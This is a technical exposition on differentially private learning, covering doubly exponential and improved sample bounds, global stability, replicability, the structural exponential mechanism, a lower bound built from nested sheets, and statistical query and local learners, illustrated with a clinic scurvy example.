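False labels can produce a sequence that no function in the class fits. In that case, the online learner changes its prediction only at the newest input, to match the label it has just seen. Its final hypothesis therefore always fits the last n examples, which are random and unaltered, and the argument about frequent outputs applies to them. Taking n = 2^(d+2)/α, rounded up, is enough to keep the error of the frequent hypothesis at or below α.

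### The doubly exponential cost

The exponent is 2^d because a tournament with d rounds needs almost 2^d correct coin-toss guesses, each of which halves the frequency of the final output.

The number of examples in a single run is also doubly exponential. A tournament uses at most 4^(d+1)·n examples on average, but discarded runs can make it much longer, so the learner has to stop at some limit. Reaching that limit must be less likely than producing the frequent hypothesis, which is itself very unlikely. The proof therefore sets the limit at 2^(2^(d+2)+1) times this bound on the average. For d = 3 and α = 0.1, the limit is about 7 · 10^14 examples.

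The first version of the paper claimed a singly exponential bound, 2^(O(d)). Bun, Livni and Moran found that the argument was wrong, and the corrected version has the bound given above. The survey *Differentially Private PAC Learning*, from September 2020, still gives the old bound. Later constructions need far fewer examples, and the bound Moran and Yan proved in October 2026 grows only like d log d.

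### From a repeated output to a private one

The second half of the proof turns any globally stable learner into a private one by holding a vote, much as Feldman and Xiao's learner for lines does. The clinic splits its sample into k disjoint blocks and runs the learner on each, and each output counts as one vote for that hypothesis. The clinic then adds noise to every nonzero count and releases all the hypotheses whose noisy counts exceed a cut-off, instead of only the winner.

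Each patient belongs to only one block, so replacing a patient can change only that block's output. However different the new output is, at most one hypothesis loses a vote and another gains one. Laplace noise with scale b = 2/ε hides this change when both hypotheses have votes before and after the change.

A hypothesis with a single vote is the remaining danger, because replacing one patient can remove it from the list. As in the earlier stability tests, the cut-off limits the probability of releasing such a hypothesis to δ. Here the cut-off is 1 + (2/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)), or about 41 votes at ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−9).

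Suppose the clinic uses the learner for point functions on 100 blocks, and 80 of them, including Ruth's, contain a patient with scurvy at level 83. The clinic will almost certainly release the point function at 83. It would almost certainly do the same without Ruth's data, because at least 79 blocks would still vote for that function.

This privacy argument does not assume that the learner is stable or that the examples are random. If the blocks all return different hypotheses, the clinic releases a default classifier, which may be useless but does not expose anyone's data. Only accuracy depends on global stability. A hypothesis with frequency η receives about ηk votes, so the number of blocks k must be of order ln(1/(ηβδ))/(ηε).

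Several hypotheses may pass the cut-off, and some may be inaccurate because the randomly chosen round of the tournament may have been the wrong one. The clinic removes hypotheses with too few votes, which leaves at most 2/η candidates. It then runs the exponential mechanism on fresh examples to choose one. This takes only ln(1/(ηβ))/(αε) further examples, up to a constant factor.

For d = 3, the guaranteed frequency is one in 34 billion, so the right hypothesis needs more than a trillion blocks to get 41 votes. The whole construction needs roughly 10^27 examples at ε = 1, δ = 10^(−9) and α = 0.1. Thresholds on eight points have d = 3, but the exponential mechanism learns them from 129 examples with β = 0.05. The theorem is valuable mainly for infinite classes, because no general private learner was known for them before.

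The theorem also shows that any class that can be learned with weak privacy can be learned with strong privacy. Suppose a class has a learner with ε = 0.1, α = β = 1/16 and δ of order 1/(n² log n). By the impossibility result, its Littlestone dimension must be finite. The new construction then gives a learner for any choice of α, β, ε and δ, with a number of examples proportional to ln(1/(βδ))/(αε), so δ can shrink exponentially with n. The proof replaces the original learner with a different one rather than improving it.

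### When no function fits, and when there are more than two labels

In the agnostic case, a clinic can first change the labels. It considers all the ways functions in the class can label the inputs in its sample, and uses the exponential mechanism to choose one that agrees with most of the real labels. Some function in the class now fits the relabelled sample, so the clinic can run a learner for the realizable case on it.

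Beimel and colleagues introduced this method for proper learners in 2015, and Alon and colleagues extended it to improper learners in 2020. Bun, Livni and Moran use it to show that finite Littlestone dimension is also enough in the agnostic setting, with on the order of (v + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) additional examples.

*Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) removes the factor 1/ε from the number of additional examples the transformation needs. The older method reached a small ε by working on a random subsample and discarding the other examples. The new method uses the whole sample to judge the possible labellings, which lowers the number of additional examples to about v/α². Agnostic learning requires about this many examples even without privacy. At ε = 0.1, the additional term becomes ten times smaller.

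Jung, Kim and Tewari (2020) showed in *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification* that the equivalence also holds for any finite number of labels. For instance, a clinic might distinguish mild, moderate and severe scurvy. In the tree that defines the Littlestone dimension, the two edges below a branching point may then carry any two different labels.

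Predicting a number instead of a label is harder to handle. Two good runs may return functions that are close everywhere but equal nowhere, so no single function gets many votes. Rounding the predictions can make the problem harder to learn. For example, functions that change only gradually can be learned online, but if we replace each value by its sign, functions that stay near zero can produce any pattern of labels on a finite set of inputs. Jung and colleagues proved that private learning implies online learning when predictions are numbers, but proved the converse only under additional conditions.

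The equivalence fails when a learner may list several labels for each input and counts as correct if the true one is among them. *Private List Learnability vs. Online List Learnability* gives the example of nondecreasing functions from the whole numbers to the labels 0, 1 and 2. An online learner that may list two labels can list 0 and 2 for every input until its first mistake, which must occur at an input with label 1. Every smaller input must then have label 0 or 1, and every larger one 1 or 2, so the learner never errs again. But no private learner exists for this class, even with two labels per input.

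### The same result from fresh data

Global stability resembles the requirement that scientific studies be replicable: a second team with new data should reach the same conclusion. A frequency of one in 34 billion falls far short of that. Ideally, η would be close to 1, but no learner can guarantee an η above 1/2 on every population.

To see why, consider a population in which everyone has the input x and the label 0. Gradually replace these people with others who have an input x₀ on which two functions in the class agree, although they disagree on x. Then gradually replace those people with others who have the input x and the label 1. Some function in the class fits the population at every stage. If some hypothesis always had a frequency above 1/2, that hypothesis would have to label x as 0 at the start and as 1 at the end, so it could not be the same one throughout. But the frequencies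 change continuously with the population, so between one hypothesis having a frequency above 1/2 and another having it, there must be a stage at which neither does. The learner for point functions, with its frequency of 1/2, is therefore as stable as possible.

Two teams can agree more often if they share their random choices. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same population, with the same internal coin tosses, return identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ. Suppose one team estimates that 41.2 percent of a population has scurvy and another estimates 41.8 percent. Both round to a grid with steps of 10 percentage points and a shared random starting point. Their results differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the two estimates, which happens with probability 6 percent.

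Learners need few shared random bits to raise their probability of agreement above 1/2. In *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, Hopkins and Moran (2025) proved that the number needed is between log(1/η) and log(1/η) + 1, where η is the highest frequency with which a learner can output the same classifier without shared bits. They also settled when globally stable learners exist in the agnostic setting, where no fixed η works for every permitted error α. If η may shrink as α does, such a learner exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite.

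### Turning replicability into privacy and back

The same vote makes a replicable algorithm private. The algorithm runs on every block with the same coin tosses, so most blocks give the same output, and a private selection rule can publish it. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) extended this known argument from PAC learning to statistical problems in general in *Stability is Stable*. At a fixed β, the private version needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε times as many examples.

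The vote also helps when each person contributes many records. If each person has enough records to run the replicable algorithm alone, each can supply one vote. Replacing all of a person's records then changes only one vote, so the privacy guarantee covers all of a person's records together rather than each record separately. The number of people needed is of order ln(1/δ)/ε, regardless of the class.

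Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one is less direct. A private algorithm's output distribution changes little when one record changes, but replicability concerns samples in which every record is new. If ε is of order 1/√n or smaller, the total change from replacing all the records is still small, because the individual changes are random and partly cancel. Two teams with separate samples then have nearly the same output distribution, but replicability also requires them to draw the same output from it.

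To do this, the teams share a list of random pairs, each consisting of a possible output and a number between 0 and 1. Each team takes the first output on the list whose number is below the probability that its own distribution gives that output. If the two distributions' probabilities for every event differ by at most 5 percentage points, the teams choose different outputs at most 9.5 percent of the time. The method requires a finite set of possible outputs.

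An algorithm can reach the required ε by running on a random subsample of about √n of its n records, so the conversion roughly squares the number of examples needed. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues proved that this increase is sometimes unavoidable. To estimate the biases of k coins, a private algorithm needs about √k samples, while a replicable one needs about k. Replicable agnostic learning needs at least about v² examples for every class.

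The number of samples needed in the realizable case is less clear. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) gives the first lower bound for finite classes that exceeds the one for ordinary learners, and raises the possibility that this number grows like (log|C|)^(3/2).

### What the conversion costs in computing time

The shared list may need about as many entries as there are possible outputs, which is usually far too many to search. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid this problem in general. Their example uses an encryption scheme in which anyone can turn an encrypted bit into a fresh random encryption of the same bit without learning the bit. The sample consists of many encryptions of one unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit.

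A private algorithm can essentially pick a random encryption from the sample and refresh it. But a fast replicable algorithm could be used to break the encryption. An eavesdropper could use the public key to encrypt 0 many times, run the algorithm on the encryptions and note its usual output, then do the same for 1. To read an intercepted message, the eavesdropper would refresh it many times, run the algorithm with the same coin tosses and see which of the two outputs appears.

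Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues also proved that if one-way functions do not exist, meaning that every easily computed function is also easy to invert, then two teams can always draw matching outputs efficiently. It is still unknown whether one-way functions alone are enough to separate the two properties.

For some learning problems, both privacy and replicability are possible in reasonable time. One example is learning parities, which are functions that return whether the sum of certain input bits is even or odd. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues had already found an efficient private learner for this class. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gave the first efficient replicable learner that works for every distribution of the inputs.

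The obvious method, solving the linear equations that the examples provide, fails if a rare kind of input gives an equation that does not follow from the others. When such an input has probability 1/n, a sample of n examples misses it about 37 percent of the time, so two teams often end up with different sets of solutions.

Noivirt and colleagues' algorithm first divides the examples into groups of independent equations and counts how many groups have the same set of solutions. It keeps only the sets whose counts exceed a random cut-off shared by both teams. The two teams' counts are usually close, so the cut-off rarely falls between them. When it does not, both teams keep the same equations, discard the few examples that do not follow from them, and use their shared coin tosses to pick the same solution.

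## How many examples privacy costs

Bun, Livni and Moran built a learner for every class of finite Littlestone dimension d, using a number of examples doubly exponential in d. Three later results lowered this general bound for approximate privacy. In 2020, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues reached about d⁶ with a proper learner. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) lowered the bound to about d⁵. In October 2026, Moran and Yan proved a bound of order d log d. The table ignores constants, smaller factors and all other parameters.

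| Result | Growth with d | Value at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bun, Livni and Moran | 2^(2^d) | about 10^308 |
| Ghazi and colleagues | d⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Lyu | d⁵ | 100,000 |
| Moran and Yan | d log d | 33 |

### Making progress without guessing labels

The number of examples was doubly exponential because the algorithm settled disagreements between runs by coin toss, and every toss had to come out right. Ghazi and colleagues found a way to use a disagreement without knowing the true label.

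Suppose two blocks of data have narrowed the class to two sets of functions, G and H, both of Littlestone dimension k. At some input x, the standard online learner predicts 0 for G and 1 for H. The learner always predicts the label for which the functions giving that label have the larger dimension, so the functions in G that label x as 1 have dimension below k, as do the functions in H that label x as 0. Whichever label x really has, the functions in both G and H that agree with it therefore have dimension at most k − 1. Each such disagreement lowers the dimension by at least one, so this can happen at most d times.

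For this to work, each block has to rule out whatever the other blocks have ruled out, without access to their records. In Lyu's version, the learner splits the sample into blocks at random and lists, for each block, the functions whose error on that block is below a limit. The limit at stage j is (1 − 1/(3d))^j · α, so with d = 10 and α = 10 percent it falls to 7.1 percent over ten stages. If the blocks are large enough, a function's errors on any two blocks differ by less than the drop in the limit from one stage to the next. A function that passes stage j on one block must then have passed stage j − 1 on all the others. So when a block moves to the next stage, it drops every function that any other block had already dropped.

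Lyu compares errors as ratios, which takes fewer examples than comparing them as differences. To estimate a single function's error to within a factor of about 1 ± 1/d when that error is near α, a block needs on the order of d²/α examples. Estimating an error of any size to within ±α/d takes on the order of d²/α² examples. The full bound fell from about d⁶ ln(1/δ)/(α²ε) to about d⁵ ln(1/δ)/(αε).

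The same scheme works for a private version of the online game, in which the learner publishes a complete hypothesis in every round. If the adversary fixes N rounds in advance, Lyu's learner makes at most about d^9.5 · log N · ln(1/δ)/ε mistakes. The previous bound was also doubly exponential in d.

### Candidates that exist because of one record

Moran and Yan returned to the exponential mechanism, which ordinarily needs a finite list of hypotheses that does not depend on the data. Many infinite classes have no suitable list. A learner could build the list from the sample instead, but then a hypothesis might be on the list only because of one person's record, and publishing that hypothesis would expose the person. Moran and Yan's structural exponential mechanism allows lists built from the sample, but makes it so unlikely to choose a hypothesis that is there only because of one record that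 δ covers the probability.

The mechanism chooses a candidate h from the list with probability proportional to

exp((ε/2) · [q(S, h) + λ·ρ(h)]).

Here q(S, h) is the score, such as the number of examples that h labels correctly. The rank ρ(h) is a whole number that is higher for simpler candidates, and λ is the bonus for each unit of rank.

Linear subspaces show how this works. Suppose each input is a vector of D measurements, and each function in the class gives label 1 to the vectors in one linear subspace of dimension at most d. With D = 3 and d = 2, the subspace is the origin alone, a line through the origin or a plane through the origin. The learner keeps only the vectors with label 1. Its candidates are all subspaces of dimension at most d that some of these vectors span, along with the origin. The score of a subspace is the number of these vectors that it contains, and its rank is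 its codimension, D minus its dimension. The bonus is

λ = 1 + (2/ε) · ln(8/δ).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), λ is about 33. Suppose 99 patients with label 1 have vectors on a single line, and Ruth, who also has label 1, has a vector off that line. There are four candidates:

| Candidate | Vectors covered | Rank | Score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | 0 | 3 | 98.4 |
| The line through the 99 vectors | 99 | 2 | 164.6 |
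| The line through Ruth's vector | 1 | 2 | 66.6 |
| The plane containing both lines | 100 | 1 | 132.8 |

Without the bonus, the learner would publish the plane with a probability of 62 percent. Anyone who knew the other 99 vectors would then learn a plane that contains Ruth's. With the bonus, the plane gains 1 for covering Ruth's vector and loses 33 for the extra dimension. Its weight relative to the line through the 99 vectors is

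exp((ε/2)(1 − λ)) = exp(−ln(8/δ)) = δ/8,

or one in eight million.

The same calculation shows that Ruth is protected in every sample. Suppose a subspace V is on the list only because of her vector. The other sample vectors in V span a smaller subspace W, which is also on the list. W has one dimension less than V and contains one fewer sample vector, so V has δ/8 times the weight of W. Each W has only one such partner, the subspace spanned by W and Ruth's vector. The candidates that would leave the list without Ruth's record therefore have a total probability of at most δ/8. Every other candidate keeps its rank when her record is removed, and its score changes by at most 1, so the privacy proof for the ordinary mechanism covers it.

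If 50 patients instead of one had vectors on the plane but off the line, all in different directions, the plane would gain 50 and lose 33. It would then be more than 5,000 times as likely as the line. The learner thus adds a dimension only when doing so takes in about 33 more patients' vectors. This makes it less accurate, because it may leave out up to about λ vectors for each dimension. With d = 10 and 10,000 patients who have label 1, Moran and Yan's bound implies that, with probability 95 percent, the learner misses at most 496 of them. In the realizable case it makes no other mistakes on the sample, since every candidate lies inside the true subspace.

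The number of examples needed is

O((d ln(1/(αεδ)) + ln(1/β)) / (αε)),

however many measurements each vector has. Subspaces have VC dimension d, so even an ordinary learner needs on the order of d examples. An earlier private learner by Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues needed on the order of d², though it also ran efficiently, which Moran and Yan do not claim for theirs.

The mechanism can also solve a system of linear equations in d unknowns when each person contributes one equation. The learner turns the equation a·x = b into the vector (a, −b), which is perpendicular to (x, 1) whenever x is a solution. If the system has a solution, all these vectors lie in a subspace of dimension at most d. The mechanism publishes a part of that subspace containing most of the vectors, and any x for which (x, 1) is perpendicular to this part satisfies the equations whose vectors lie in it. For fixed α,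 β, ε and δ, a number of equations proportional to d is enough for the learner to satisfy a fraction 1 − α of them.

### A rank for every class

Most classes have no geometric dimension, so Moran and Yan define the rank in terms of the Littlestone dimension. A hypothesis h has a high rank if functions in the class that agree with it on a few inputs can still differ in many ways on the others. It is allowed as an output if, for every choice of d + 1 inputs, some function in the class agrees with h on all of them. It has rank at least r if, in addition, for every s from 1 to r and every choice of d + 1 − s inputs, the functions in the class that agree with h on those inputs have Littlestone dimension at least s.

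Point functions have d = 1, so the only possible ranks are 0 and 1. The function that labels everything 0 has rank 1, because its label at any one input rules out only the point function at that input, and the rest still have dimension 1. The point function at 83 has rank 0, because its label of 1 at 83 rules out every other function. The mechanism's candidates are the all-0 function and the point functions at levels that occur in the sample.

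In the general construction, the bonus is λ = 1 + (2/ε) · ln(8B/δ), with B = 4(d + 1). For point functions, with ε and δ as before, λ is about 37. If Ruth is the only patient with scurvy in the sample and her level is 83, the point function at 83 has at most one 64-millionth of the weight of the all-0 function. If 60 patients have scurvy at that level, the point function at 83 is about 100,000 times as likely as the all-0 function. So the rank leads to much the same behaviour as the stability test for point functions.

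The factor B appears because several candidates may vanish at once when one person leaves. The proof matches each vanishing candidate with a simpler one that remains. For subspaces, each remaining candidate is matched with at most one vanishing candidate. For a general class, it may be matched with up to B^t vanishing candidates that are t ranks lower, but each of these has at most (δ/(8B))^t of the remaining candidate's weight. Together they have at most (δ/8)^t of that weight, and the sum over all t is still small.

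To keep the number of candidates this low, the learner groups functions by how they label the sample and chooses candidates in each group from the highest rank down. Each candidate comes with at most d test inputs, and the learner skips every lower-ranked function in the group that agrees with the candidate on all of them. If the learner still chose too many functions of the same rank, some of them would form a family in which almost all members agree at each input. Moran and Yan prove that the majority vote of such a family has a higher rank than its members. The vote must therefore agree with some higher-ranked candidate on that candidate's test inputs. Since almost all members agree with the vote at each input, at least one member agrees with it on all the test inputs. The learner would have skipped that member, which is a contradiction.

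The resulting bound for every class of Littlestone dimension d is

n = O((d ln(d/(αεδ)) + ln(1/β)) / (αε)).

For d = 3, ε = 1, δ = 10^(−9) and α = 0.1, the construction of Bun, Livni and Moran needed roughly 10^27 examples. Moran and Yan's learner needs fewer than 10,000 to keep the training error below 5 percent with probability above 97 percent. Getting from that training error to an error of 10 percent on new patients takes no more examples than it does without privacy.

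Unlike the learner of Ghazi and colleagues, this one is improper, meaning that it may publish a function outside the class, such as the all-0 function when the class contains only point functions. As a function of d alone, the bound is optimal up to the logarithm, because some classes, including the subspaces, have v = d.

### The log-star conjecture

For thresholds, d log d examples are far more than necessary, because about log* d are enough, ignoring the other parameters. The best general lower bound was of order v + log* d, where the second term comes from the theorem of Alon and colleagues. Several researchers therefore considered the conjecture that a number of examples polynomial in v and log* d is always enough. Privacy would then have required few extra examples for classes of small VC dimension, since log* d is at most 5 for any d up to 2^65,536.

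The known learners for natural classes supported this idea. Linear classifiers on a grid need a number of examples polynomial in the number of measurements and log* T. Combining classes does not change this much. Suppose a clinic flags a patient only if age, blood pressure and cholesterol all exceed their cut-offs. This rule combines three threshold functions, but the labels show only the final result. Karni and Tsfadia give a private learner for any fixed combination of k classes that have proper private learners. It needs about √k/ε times as many examples as learning one component with error of order α/k, or √k/ε times an ordinary VC term if that term is larger. An earlier method used a separate sample for each component, which multiplied the number of examples by k.

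Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, made the conjecture and proved it for v = 1. The proof uses Ben-David's observation that the inputs of these classes can be arranged in a tree, after swapping the labels at some inputs if necessary. Every function then gives label 1 exactly to the inputs on a path down from the root. For thresholds that give label 1 up to the cut-off, the tree is a single branch, with level 1 at the top. For point functions, every input hangs directly from the root.

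Yan's learner splits the sample into on the order of log* d blocks, up to logarithmic factors. The labels in each block force certain other inputs to have label 1, and these inputs form the upper part of the true function's path. For thresholds, they are the levels up to the largest positive in the block. The learner then takes two steps:

1. It privately selects a length near the median of the blocks' path lengths, using the interior point algorithm for thresholds.
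2. Among all the paths of that length, it uses a private selection rule to find the one that many blocks support. Only one path can have any support, because all the blocks' paths are parts of the same true path.

The second step is trivial for thresholds, since the tree has only one input at each depth, and the first step hardly matters for point functions, because the length is either 0 or 1. The tree's depth is at most about 2^d, and log*(2^d) is log* d + 1, so the learner needs about log* d/(αε) examples. The earlier log-star bound for classes with v = 1 depended on the number of inputs, which can be infinite even when d = 1. Yan also gives a proper learner, which needs about 1/(α^2.5 ε) additional examples.

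In an open problem for the COLT 2026 conference, Nissim and colleagues asked whether the conjecture holds for every class. For thresholds, an online learner may make about log|C| mistakes even though v = 1, but nobody had found evidence that private learners need a similarly large number of examples. Moran and Yan still described the log-star question as open in October 2026. In November, Stemmer and Tsfadia proved the conjecture false.

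### Lines on a stack of sheets

For every d ≥ 4, Stemmer and Tsfadia construct a finite class with v = 2 and Littlestone dimension d. Any learner for it with α = β = 1/10, ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs

n = Ω(d log d)

examples, even if it is improper. They obtained the first constructions and proofs in long exchanges with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and then simplified them. (Moran and Yan had likewise used ChatGPT to derive their algorithms and proofs.)

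The construction starts from lines in the plane, where an input is a point, labeled 1 if it lies on the true line. This class has v = d = 2 and is easy to learn privately. To raise d, we add more planes. The line in each new plane is the previous plane's line moved up or down by some amount. An input in a later plane consists of a point and a list of all the shifts up to that plane. It has label 1 only if the point lies on that plane's line and every shift in the list is correct.

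Suppose the first line is y = 2x + 1 and the second is 5 units higher. The point (4, 14) on the second sheet, with the claimed shift 5, has label 1. A learner that sees this example knows that the shift is 5 and that (4, 9) lies on the first line. One more point, such as (1, 3) on the first sheet, then determines both lines. But knowing the first line gives a learner no information about the shift. Even if a learner knows the lines on the first ten sheets, an adversary can force a mistake on the eleventh, so d grows with the number of sheets.

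The VC dimension remains 2. Take three inputs that can all have label 1. If the input on the highest sheet has label 1, all the shifts in its list are correct. Points from different sheets never coincide after a shift, because the sheets use different horizontal coordinates. If one of the other two inputs also has label 1, we therefore have two distinct points on the same line, which determine the label of the third input. The class cannot label the three inputs in every possible way.

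This version is still easy to learn privately, because the learner can move every point back to the first sheet and look for a single line there. Stemmer and Tsfadia prevent this by hiding which sheets belong together. There is now a large public collection of sheets, and the name of each sheet is a set of words. The examples come from a secret nested sequence of m = d − 2 sheets,

F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ F_m.

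A learner can see the name of the sheet an example comes from, and can use the example's list to move the point to any sheet whose name is a subset of that name. However, many different sequences pass through the same sheet, so the learner does not know which smaller sheet all the examples share. The names also have a structure that keeps v at 2. Among any three sheets, two already determine the smallest sheet that contains all three, and the lists of those two together make up the list of that smallest sheet.

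### Where privacy hides one sheet

First consider an easier task, where an algorithm sees the sheet names of the n examples and must output any one word from the largest sheet, F_m. Without privacy, one example is enough, because every word in its sheet name also belongs to F_m. A private algorithm cannot simply copy a word from one person's record.

Every word in F_m first appears at some level j, meaning that it is in F_j but not in the sheet before it. Suppose we blank out all the examples from F_j and reveal all the other sheets in the sequence. By design, exactly r = (m + 1)⁴ sheets could be F_j, all equally likely, and no two of them add the same new word. The word the algorithm names is therefore new at level j with probability at most 1/r.

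By group privacy, putting the k missing examples back can raise the probability to at most e^k/r, plus a term that depends on δ. In Stemmer and Tsfadia's distribution, half the examples are blank, so on average only n/(2m) come from any one level. With n = 2m, for instance, about one example comes from each level.

An algorithm that succeeds with probability 4/5 must name a word that first appears at one of the m levels, so its probabilities for the separate levels add up to at least 4/5. Averaging over the random number k gives

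4/5 ≤ (m/r)·μ + (mδ/(e − 1))·(μ − 1), where μ = (1 + (e − 1)/(2m))^n.

If n were only proportional to m, μ would be bounded by a constant. The first term would then be tiny because r is about m⁴. The second term would also shrink as m grows, because δ = n^(−1.1). For the inequality to hold, μ must grow at least like m^0.1, which requires n to be of order m log m.

For a class with d = 1,002, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−9), the inequality requires about 16,400 examples.

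### Finding a word with a classifier

The lower bound carries over to learning because we can use an accurate classifier for the class to find a word in F_m. Given only the sheet names, we choose the lines ourselves, turn each name into a labelled example and run the private learner on these examples. We then find the word using only the learner's classifier and the lines we chose, so by post-processing the word is as private as the classifier.

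To make this possible, Stemmer and Tsfadia replace the simple shifts with secret tags. The tag of a sheet D is a number (its key) and a random line (its adjustment). The line on a sheet B starts as a common line. For every sheet D that contains B, we add D's adjustment multiplied by the sum of the keys of all sheets disjoint from D. The list on B contains the tags of all sheets that do not contain B. Each example shows the line's height at some coordinate without the last binary digit, which is the label. A classifier that has no information about the line can only guess this digit.

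We test whether each sheet D could be F_m. We replace D's key with each of its possible values, recompute the lines and lists, and measure the classifier's accuracy on each sheet. If the true key gives the highest accuracy on any sheet, we discard D.

This test almost never discards F_m. A sheet's key affects only the lines on sheets disjoint from it, and all the examples come from sheets inside F_m, so the classifier contains no information about the key of F_m. There are so many possible keys that the true one has less than a 1 percent chance of coming out best on even one sheet.

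The test almost always discards D if D is disjoint from F_m. When D has its true key, an accurate classifier must do well on at least one sheet of the secret sequence. A wrong key changes the line on that sheet by an amount that includes a multiple of F_m's adjustment. No example reveals this adjustment, so the classifier does no better than guessing when the key is wrong.

The remaining sheets are then F_m itself and others that share at least one word with it. We still do not know which one is F_m, but we can construct a word that belongs to it. All words have the same length, and each sheet consists of all the words with certain letters in certain positions. At each position, we take a letter that some remaining sheet requires there, or an arbitrary letter if none requires one. Where F_m requires a letter, no other remaining sheet can require a different one, because the two sheets share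 a word. The resulting word therefore belongs to F_m.

### Equal dimensions, different costs

The theorem also rules out a weaker version of the conjecture, with log d in place of log* d. It shows that Moran and Yan's d log d is the best possible general bound up to constant factors, even among classes with v = 2. For v = 1, Yan's learner never needs more than about log* d examples.

Some classes with VC dimension v = 2 can be learned privately from few examples. One example is the class of intervals on a scale of T points, where each function gives label 1 between two cut-offs and 0 elsewhere. The Littlestone dimension of this class grows with log T. Adding one point to the scale raises this dimension by at most 1, so for every d ≥ 2 there is a scale on which the intervals have Littlestone dimension exactly d. An interval combines two threshold functions, so a private learner needs only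 about log* d examples. The nested sheets require d log d examples for the same v and d.

According to Stemmer and Tsfadia, Dharangutte and Sanyal had already found classes with the same v and d for which the number of examples needed to learn privately differs by a polynomial factor. This ruled out a formula in v and d that is accurate up to logarithmic factors, but not one accurate up to a polynomial. Comparing intervals with nested sheets rules out that kind too.

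The dependence on δ is less clear. For a fixed δ, Stemmer and Tsfadia's lower bound is of order

d · log(1 + min{d³, 1/(dδ)}).

As δ shrinks, the lower bound stops growing once it reaches the order of d log d, whereas Moran and Yan's upper bound keeps growing with ln(1/δ). If δ is at least 1/d, the lower bound is only of order 1/δ.

### The size of the class

The lower bound from the nested sheets is very weak relative to the size of the class. The construction builds the sheet names in m steps, and each step replaces a set of X words with all r^X strings of length X. The size of the class is therefore a tower of about m exponentials, and the number of examples the class requires grows only slightly faster than log*|C|.

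Stemmer and Tsfadia give a second family of classes with v = 2 that are much smaller for the same cost. It has no tags, lists or lines. A function in the class corresponds to a single word on the first sheet of the secret sequence, an input is a possible last sheet, and the label is 1 if that sheet contains the word. The sheets come from a finite group, whose mixing properties replace the test with the keys. Hiding one sheet again leaves many possibilities for it, and the same kind of argument shows that a private learner needs at least

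Ω(log log log|C|)

examples, with ε and δ as before.

The exponential mechanism needs at most on the order of log|C| examples, so a very large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for classes of small VC dimension. For neural networks with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, log|C| is at most 32,000, while log log log|C| is at most about 3.9. The theorem partly answers the question of Nissim and colleagues by proving that the number of examples that privacy requires can grow without limit even when v stays at 2. It is still unknown whether privacy could require thousands of extra examples for a class of this size and small VC dimension, or only a few more than an ordinary learner needs.

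## Private learners that run in reasonable time

The bounds so far cover the number of examples but not computing time. For a class of 2^40 functions, the exponential mechanism needs only about 780 patients at ε = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, but it has to score more than a trillion functions on all of them. Each extra bit in the description of a function adds about 18 patients and doubles the number of functions to score. A learner can easily check a single classifier privately by counting the classifier's mistakes and adding noise to the count. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that the difficulty is finding a good classifier among exponentially many.

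Theorists call a learner efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the inputs, 1/α, 1/ε and log(1/β). Some classes have a shortcut that makes the exponential mechanism efficient, but most do not. For example, the eight patients in the scurvy sample divide the scale into nine intervals, and all cut-offs within an interval make the same mistakes. The learner can therefore pick an interval first and then a random cut-off inside it, which is fast even on a 64-bit scale.

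### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model to study learning from mislabelled data. The learner submits a function g of a single example and receives the average of g over the population, accurate to within a tolerance τ, without seeing any examples. Blum and colleagues observed in 2005 that any efficient statistical query learner has an efficient private version, which computes each average from the sample and adds noise. If g lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of the n records changes its average by at most 1/n, so Laplace noise with scale 1/(εn) makes that average ε-differentially private. For t averages, the private learner can give each a privacy parameter of ε/t, which keeps the total at ε but raises the noise scale to t/(εn).

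Suppose a clinic records 40 yes-or-no findings per patient, and the true rule gives label 1 to patients who have every finding in a certain set. For each finding, the learner estimates the share of the population that has label 1 but lacks the finding. This share is zero for a finding that the rule requires. The learner keeps every finding whose noisy estimate is at most 0.125 percent and publishes the rule that requires all of them. If the noise in each estimate stays below 0.125 percentage points, the published rule includes every required finding, and each superfluous one wrongly rejects at most 0.25 percent of the population. Since there are only 40 findings, the total error is at most 10 percent.

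With 200,000 patients and ε = 1, the noise has scale 0.0002, and the learner succeeds with more than 95 percent probability. It needs far more patients than the exponential mechanism, which needs 780, but it takes about 8 million steps instead of more than 800 trillion.

### When each person randomizes their own record

In the local model, patients do not trust the clinic with their records, so they randomize their answers themselves, as in the coin-toss survey, and the clinic sees only the randomized answers. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that local learners can learn the same classes as statistical query learners when both are limited to polynomially many queries and the tolerance is not too small.

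One direction is simple, because patients can add the noise themselves. To estimate the average of a function g with values −1 and 1, each patient computes g on their own record, adds Laplace noise with scale 2/ε and sends in the result. Averaging cancels part of the noise. With 10,000 patients and ε = 1, the remaining noise is typically about 0.028, roughly 100 times larger than if the clinic held the records and added noise once to the average.

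For the other direction, we have to imitate a patient's randomized message using only averages over the population. We run the patient's randomizing procedure on a made-up record and obtain a message w. Privacy guarantees that a real patient would send w with nearly the same probability, up to a factor of e^ε. We then keep w with probability

p(w) / (e^ε · q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability that a random patient sends w, and q(w) is its probability under the made-up record. If we reject w, we try again. The messages we keep have the same distribution as real ones, and we need e^ε attempts on average. Since p(w) is an average over the population, a statistical query can estimate it.

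### Solving equations privately

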